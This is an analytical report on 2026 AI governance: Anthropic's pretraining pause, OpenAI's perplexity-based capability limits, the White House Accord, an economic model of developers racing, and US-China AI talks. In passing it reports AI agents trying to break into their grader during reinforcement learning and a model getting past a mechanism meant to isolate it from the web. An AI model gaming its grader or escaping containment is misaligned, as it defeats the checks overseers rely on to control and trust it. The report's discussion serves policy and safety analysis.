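Amodei also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous models. It would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors. The wait Anthropic will adopt alone is less than a quarter of the shorter period. The difference is a rough measure of competitive pressure, because Anthropic says it would accept the longer wait if its rivals had to do the same.

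Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh. The rise gives no sign that a short delay frightens shareholders, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much restraint would hurt a company in the long term.

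### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to add safeguards before each increase in ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They named no outside body to check compliance, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

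Setting a limit requires a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model, after pretraining, predicts the next fragment of text. The model gives each possible fragment a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and its perplexity is e^loss.

For GPT-3.5, a loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of e^0.99 ≈ 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

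GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. At a loss of about 0.76, which is a perplexity of 2.1 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stop before their models' loss fell below an agreed level, and wait until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

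Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that developers already track, and it falls fairly steadily as pretraining improves. A drop can therefore signal a stronger model before anyone has built products on it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors how advanced its models were, so this was a small step toward openness that carried a competitive disadvantage.

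Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to collaborate, but raised several objections to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. A limit on loss would treat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the same, since both have a loss of about 0.904, although they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Kaplan uses.

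Kaplan also points out that companies' loss figures can't be compared. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same as 0.76 at Anthropic. An independent evaluator could partly fix this by giving every company's models the same secret test.

His most important objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get a high score by cheating, and the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident tried to break into their grader. Perplexity therefore seems useful as one of several warning signs, but unsafe as the only limit.

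### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how far Anthropic's measures would push back the dates when AI reaches certain capabilities. Because the model's inputs are very uncertain, the group reports the median of a wide range of results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only 2 to 3 days for the pretraining delay, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research.

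| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
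| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | Runaway recursive self-improvement | 1 year |

The first figure is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. As a simplified example, suppose the next model would have made research 6% faster. Getting it 42 days late then loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. The true delay could be much longer, up to six weeks, if dangerous capabilities depend on the particular pretraining run that is delayed.

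The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Its effect also grows as progress speeds up, since a two-week-old model is then further behind the newest one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo argue that combining a waiting period with a cap on computing power would be best if politics allowed, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period has more of its effect later.

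A cap also reduces the financial cost of restraint. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company would still earn money from its chips, which matters when it has signed long contracts for them. An independent auditor would have to check the figures, because a company could otherwise report research computing as computing that serves customers.

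Lifland welcomes Amodei's steps but thinks they are far too small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about whether good engineering can make the risk very small within a year or two, and nobody has strong evidence on that.

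### Are the leaders protecting their lead?

Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was ahead and preparing to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's June essay appeared days after the company had reportedly filed for a listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may also have hoped to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

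A slowdown that applies equally to everyone helps the leader by making it hard to overtake, while a delay by the leader alone lets competitors catch up. Anthropic has asked for a general slowdown and has also delayed on its own, which is some evidence of sincerity, though six weeks is a small sacrifice. Some of the July signatories work for companies that are behind, such as Meta, and those companies would lose from a slowdown that kept them behind.

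The details of a rule help show which companies it would protect. A waiting period for significantly more capable models would first delay the company with the best model, giving its rivals a chance to catch up. Audits and evaluators cost a small company about as much as they cost a large one, so requiring them could help the leaders unless the rules exempt smaller developers.

Some people doubt that the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replies that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the delay with Anthropic's earlier plans.

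A third reader, RogerDearnaley, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make things worse. But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, they all keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly criticizes the "race to the top". He says it leads other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices.

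Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states mostly free to pass stricter ones, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from being sued for harm. A company that only wanted to use regulation to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. The wording of the bills Anthropic supports in Congress is a better test of its motives than an essay, because a few words about state law or liability can undo much of what Amodei promises in the essay.

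## The White House Accord of September 2026 and a model of its effect on speed

Seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but each remains free to develop AI as fast as it can. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines the effects of that freedom in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a mathematical model of developers racing for one prize. In the model, audits can make AI safer but don't slow the race.

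### Early access to new models

Before the accord, the US government had mostly asked for an early look at new models. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the White House up to 30 days to review a frontier model before its public release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), national security agencies would look mainly at models with strong hacking skills and have no authority to block a launch.

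A voluntary review is a small case of unilateral restraint, because a developer that submits its model may wait a month while a rival outside the framework releases its own.

The government could also compel developers to act. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. Developers therefore had reason to comply with later requests even though those requests were voluntary.

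On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to go over the testing framework. Only a select group of companies would see the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Secrecy may protect information about dangerous capabilities, but it also makes the framework less useful for building trust, because a company that hasn't read the rules can't rely on its rivals' compliance with them.

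### The text of the accord

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. They signed for Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Meta, Google and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists four layers of controls and audits that each company promised to put in place:

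1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that its models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and fix any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Outsiders assess independently whether the controls work.
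4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and it doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. Its signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law at some point.

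Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies already followed several of the accord's recommendations. But existing controls can fail. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An outside auditor might have found that weakness earlier.

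Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was a fair summary in September, when the accord had no deadlines and nobody to follow it up. Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers in October to report incidents. The White House published the first dates on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

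| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

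The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Even so, the accord covers more of the industry than the promises of 12 September did, because SpaceX and Google, which made no commitments that day, have now agreed to hire an auditor.

### The developers in Gan's model

None of these deadlines affects how fast a company trains its next model. Gan models a "takeoff period" to estimate how much that matters. The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field.

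Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The main scenario has three developers, and each uses 45% of its computing power for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Each developer chooses only the share for capability research, which it sets once for the whole period.

A higher share shortens the takeoff, but less than proportionally. Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to about 22, rather than doubling it to 36, because every developer's computing power doubles every six months and a slower developer therefore has more chips when it reaches each later stage.

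In the model, the danger is that developers lose control of their AI. It comes partly from training stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows, and partly from having capable systems in use at all. Safety research steadily reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Slowing down gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to existing systems. In the main scenario, the extra research time has the larger effect, so delay reduces risk overall.

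If no catastrophe happens, every developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it, whereas in the 2013 race model the team with the highest score always wins. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much the market rewards finishing early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

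A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses and the prize. Each developer therefore has a selfish reason to be careful, but also imposes risk on the others.

### When one more month of delay is worth it

Gan adds up the danger over the takeoff period in a number called the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H. If V is 8.3%, a month's delay by the whole industry lowers H by 0.083, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 73%.

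Suppose first that a common rule delays all three developers by a month. Their chances of winning the prize don't change, so they lose only by getting their money later, at a discount rate r of 0.25% a month. The delay is worth it for them if V is greater than r.

A developer that delays alone makes a different calculation, where N is the number of developers.

1. Only one Nth of the industry's danger comes from its own AI, so its delay lowers the hazard by V/N. With three developers, that is a third of V.
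2. It gets its money a month later, which costs it r, or 0.25%.
3. It also falls a month behind. Its chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs it 1.67% of 3B, or 0.05B. It had expected to earn B from its business and another B from its one-in-three chance of the prize, so it loses 0.05B out of 2B, or 2.5%. The general formula for this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry. Here π is 3B/6B, or 0.5.
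4. The delay therefore pays only if V/N is greater than r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With the numbers from the main scenario, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.75% + 7.5%. A racing developer will accept a month of delay only if it is worth at least about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. All three developers would benefit from taking a delay worth between 0.25% and 8.3% together, but none of them will take it alone.

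Of the 8.3%, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from the hazard externality (each developer ignores the danger to its rivals), and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. An audit doesn't change any of these numbers, so the accord has no effect on speed in the model.

### How much a common rule would slow the race

Gan then calculates where developers stop speeding up in different situations.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
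|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table is the one under which the three developers together earn the most money. It gives no weight to deaths, losses outside the industry or what customers would pay to get better AI sooner. Selfish companies would slow down this much if they could hold one another to the rule.

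Computing power keeps doubling in the model, and by month 69 each developer has about 2,900 times as much as at the start. A research share of 0.06% is then more than three times what a racing developer first used for research, even though it looks like a near-total ban. Investors would probably not pay for this growth if the companies could hardly use it to build better models. The version with at most 12 months of delay is easier to imagine, and it still cuts the risk from 75% to 47%.

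The contest for the prize and the hazard externality make each other worse. If developers stopped competing for the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. But if they first took full account of the danger they cause one another, the risk would fall to 33%, and ending the contest afterward would account for 39% of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for about 65% of the improvement. A policy that reduced either force would therefore help a great deal, even if it didn't affect the other.

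### More developers

With two developers, each accepts a month of delay if the delay is worth at least 5%. The threshold rises to 8.3% with three developers and 10.6% with four, because each new rival is one more company to win the prize from, and each developer accounts for a smaller share of the shared danger.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also found that a more divided industry is more dangerous. The firms in their model share a fixed pool of resources, while in Gan's model every new developer brings its own computing power. The agreement between two such different models is some evidence for the result, although both are theoretical.

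The result is less clear if each new developer also adds its own danger. Developers may then race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Competition authorities usually want more competitors, so they and safety regulators could easily work against each other.

### One developer's restraint

If only one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is only 27% of what a common rule at the same level would achieve.

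Most of this improvement comes from nearly eliminating one of the three sources of danger, not from setting an example. If the two rivals had kept racing at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61% under the model's formulas. Their slower pace lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

Even that small response depends on the size of the prize. In the main scenario, a slight slowdown by one developer does not affect its rivals. If the prize were smaller compared with the businesses, the rivals would react to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

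A promise by all three to slow down would not hold either, because once they had slowed down, each would gain by breaking it. This supports Anthropic's view that it can't do much alone. But in this model, a single company that is willing to give up the race still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points.

### Open publication

The model's most surprising result is that if every developer published its capability research immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would produce, even without one. No developer could get ahead, because every discovery would reach all of them at the same time. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would bear the full danger of its own work.

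This differs from the 2013 finding that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team can catch up by reading a rival's research, but not just by knowing that the rival is ahead.

Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall well short of this ideal. A company that published after six months would keep a six-month head start, and companies would hold some research back. Foreign rivals would read the papers too. The model also counts only the danger of losing control of AI, and leaves out the risk that publishing everything could help people who want to use AI to build weapons or break into computers.

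Open publication is a poor policy on present evidence, but considering it helps explain why secrecy is so valuable to developers. Anthropic may well have acted responsibly in cutting parts of METR's report, but the cuts also protected the kind of lead that makes racing worthwhile in the model.

### More safety work

The accord may lead companies to do more safety research, though it doesn't require any particular amount. Gan models this by raising every developer's safety share from 5% of computing power to 25%. Racing developers respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% with the same safety share under a common rule.

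Developers race faster because extra safety makes each month of delay less valuable. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the model's formulas would give a risk of about 46%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. When audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it, faster racing also cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

A policy that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 21 percentage points would still be one of the most valuable in history, even if developers could have lowered it further by also slowing down.

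### Testing the model

No takeoff has happened, so Gan could not observe how fast developers race during one. The model takes the 50% research share as given and sets κ to the value that makes developers choose it, so the large role of the contest is partly a result of that assumption. The calculation does show that if developers race at 50% when a month of delay is worth 8.3%, impatience and the hazard externality can't explain it, because together they account for only 0.75%. Something else must then be pushing the developers, and a contest for a prize is a plausible candidate.

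The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an input, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Other estimates are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Gan repeats the analysis with 25%.

| | Risk of 75% in a race | Risk of 25% in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month that a racing developer requires | 8.3% | 1.7% |
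| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest (average of the two orders) | 65% | 44% |

At 25%, the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does. Below about 12%, the calculation fails, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would raise developers' research share above 50%. Someone who agrees with the typical surveyed researcher therefore can't use this model to show that the prize drives the race.

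But a common rule is still justified in the model, though its benefit is much smaller. Even if the risk in a race is only 5%, a month of delay gains 0.31%, which is more than the 0.25% it loses.

The fit also fails when the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. With the same total danger spread over fewer months, each extra month spent with dangerous models adds more risk, so slowing down a little can be worse than either going at full speed or almost stopping. A takeoff this short is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months. The exact numbers change in this case, but a race remains far more dangerous than a common rule. When Gan leaves κ at 0.075 and assumes a nine-month takeoff, developers race at 95% and the risk is 77%, compared with about 10% under a common rule.

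A more serious weakness is that developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so four racing developers put 95% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and sell none of it. Anthropic couldn't do this, because it needs billions of dollars of revenue every quarter to pay for its computing contracts. The need for revenue would limit the most extreme racing, so the model probably exaggerates how fast four or more developers would go. It may also exaggerate how much they would speed up after an increase in safety work.

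Finally, the model's results depend on safety research making progress. Gan set the rate of progress so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, again following a judgement by the AI Futures Project. If safety research made no progress, delay would only expose developers to danger for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. The model assumes how much safer a year's delay would make AI, so it can't be used to settle the old disagreement about that.

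### Rivals that can react

Developers in Gan's model choose their speed once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a promise. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, and Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful that firms will hold back without outside rules when the danger is high enough.

Real developers can also react to one another, but they can't always see their rivals' progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, and Gan notes that a secret advance would improve a cheater's odds even under a common rule. The two models disagree about whether voluntary pacing can last, but both make it more valuable to know what rivals are doing.

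### The case for the accord

The accord could matter most if Congress or the companies later agree to limit capability research. Such a limit can work only if someone outside a company can see how it uses its chips. Under the accord, each of the six companies will have an external auditor, an internal team that checks its safety controls, and directors who receive reports from both. These people could start checking compliance with a limit much sooner than a new agency, which would first have to hire staff and negotiate access.

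For now the auditors only assess whether safety controls work, and nothing in the accord lets them tell a rival or the public how fast a company is moving. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may also be reluctant to criticise it, as happens in financial auditing. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators with employee-like access would be a better basis for checking compliance with a limit.

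Audits also have direct benefits that Gan's model omits because it treats safety only as an amount of research. An auditor who finds that an AI system can escape its test environment may prevent an accident without anyone doing more safety research. Such failures have already happened at several developers, so this benefit is less speculative than anything in Gan's model about a future takeoff.

Leaving speed out of the accord also has practical advantages. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, thinks the signatories' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and these would be much greater if competitors met to agree on how slowly to develop their products. The omission probably also made the accord easier for the companies to sign, especially Meta, whose chief executive had called for faster American innovation a month earlier.

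Supporters may hope that Congress will eventually turn the accord into law. A law would make the audits compulsory, so companies could not drop them when they became expensive. It would slow companies down only if Congress also limited something that affects speed, such as the share of computing power used for capability research. Companies may also use the accord to argue that no law is needed.

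The contracts that the six companies sign with their auditors by 31 December will be better evidence of the accord's effect on speed than its text. An auditor could help enforce a limit on speed later if it has access to records of how a company divides its computing power and permission to report them to the government, but not if it only reviews documents the company has selected.

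## The US-China summit of September 2026

The White House Accord covers only American companies, so it does not constrain China, the rival those companies most often cite as a reason not to slow down. A few days before the accord, Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, on a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither promised to slow AI development.

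### Two versions of one agreement

The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said then that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

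Bessent expected meetings within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't decided who would attend or what they would discuss, and that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. Officials finally discussed AI just before the summit, alongside trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

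The two governments published slightly different accounts of the result. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026. It also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (both statements quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's official list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and doesn't use the new term.

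The summit agreement includes the right parties but lacks the other three things a safety agreement needs. It doesn't limit training or computing power, give either side a right to inspect, or set a penalty for hiding an incident. The United States, at least, intended these omissions. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

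Even the channel is mostly undefined. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but Stan notes that the White House didn't explain which incidents would qualify. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

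The summit may still have been useful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argues that regular contact between officials could stabilize relations more than friendship between two leaders can. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

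### The follow-up in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific countries. Accounts of what they settled on AI differ.

| Who described the meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Trump, to NBC | Both leaders want at least "minimum guardrails", which they didn't define |
| Xinhua, China's state news agency | Xi called for coordination on security risks and for AI to stay under human control |
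| Bessent, to CNBC | Both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement |

Trump's comments come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent's come from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most specific result, according to Bessent, was an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

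But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention a military agreement. Bessent's wording is also loose, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is "involved" in each decision. Neither country could easily check how the other's officers use their software.

It isn't clear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported comments afterwards mention a separate session or any exchange of methods.

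### What each side wants

Trump wants the United States to stay ahead, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because they might weaken American leadership. By early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These positions are compatible if he accepts only guardrails that don't slow American developers, which would rule out pacing.

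Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that sees its lead as a safety measure will find it hard to give up any of it for a safety agreement.

Xi has said more about the risks. At both summits he called for AI to remain under human control, and after the first, China's foreign minister said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). He may well mean it, since a government that tests chatbots for political loyalty has its own reasons to fear AI it can't control. But he gives up little by making the call, because it doesn't specify any limit on development. A slowdown would also help China if it applied mainly to the country that is ahead.

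Chinese developers have a commercial interest in catching up, whether or not their government is racing to superintelligence. Many let anyone download their models' weights for free. This wins users abroad who might not trust a Chinese cloud service, and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices for slightly better models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to customise, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

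Chinese companies' strategy of releasing their models' weights conflicts with the aim that Bessent set for the talks in May, because nobody can recall released weights from criminals or terrorists. If the two governments agreed to keep the weights of the most capable models private, American companies that sell access to closed models would lose little, while Chinese companies would lose one of their main ways to compete.

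The Chinese government has an interest in spreading the technology too. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

### How chip controls help and hinder an agreement

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier models. The policy changed again the week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. These are the main rules at the start of December 2026, mostly as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis:

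- **Direct sales.** Chinese companies can buy chips up to Nvidia's H200, its second tier, if the seller has a licence.
- **Rented computing.** An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, while the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.
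- **Existing rentals.** Data centres that already provide this much have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.
- **Countries on the route to China.** Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company.

The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce it after protests from industry and allied governments.

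Controls on China's access to computing power can make an American slowdown less risky by slowing China too, which weakens the most common objection to a slowdown. Parrack's case for pacing American developers depends on America's large advantage in computing power, which would shrink if China could buy or rent whatever it wanted.

The United States could also offer China chips or rented computing power in exchange for restraint. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a supply of computing power worth more than 2 to China would remove the temptation to cheat, as long as the supply would end if China broke the agreement. Rentals would work better than chips, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer in minutes, while a seller can't take back a chip. The new rule restricts rentals while direct sales of H200s continue, so it removes the more useful offer, though the government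 could restore that option by granting licences.

Any such offer will lose value as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said China had placed few orders for H200s while it tried to build its own supply, although he thought it was "probably many years behind". Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. The low orders are some evidence for this, though state media have reason to make American pressure look futile. China seems willing to accept less computing power now to depend less on the United States later.

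The same controls give China a reason to distrust any limit the United States proposes. The Commerce Department filed the new rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and it took effect the day of the meeting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, so Bessent's department helped write the restrictions while he was arranging the safety dialogue. If he later proposed a cap on computing power for both countries, Chinese officials could easily see it as another way to keep China in second place.

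In the 2013 race model, the leader's safest level is its lead divided by enmity. If chip controls doubled America's lead but also doubled enmity, that level wouldn't change. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't use the model to determine whether the controls are worthwhile. It does show why a longer lead may not make the leader safer.

Chipmakers want to sell to China, which provided about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, or 13% of the total. The US government has a financial interest too, because when Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, he said it would receive 25% of the proceeds. Neither the chipmakers nor the government is gaining much at present, because there are so few orders. But unconditional sales made for profit give China computing power without getting any restraint in return.

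### The incident channel and the nuclear hotline

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive.

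The hotline proved useful in 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to explain the flights to the Soviet leadership, which might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

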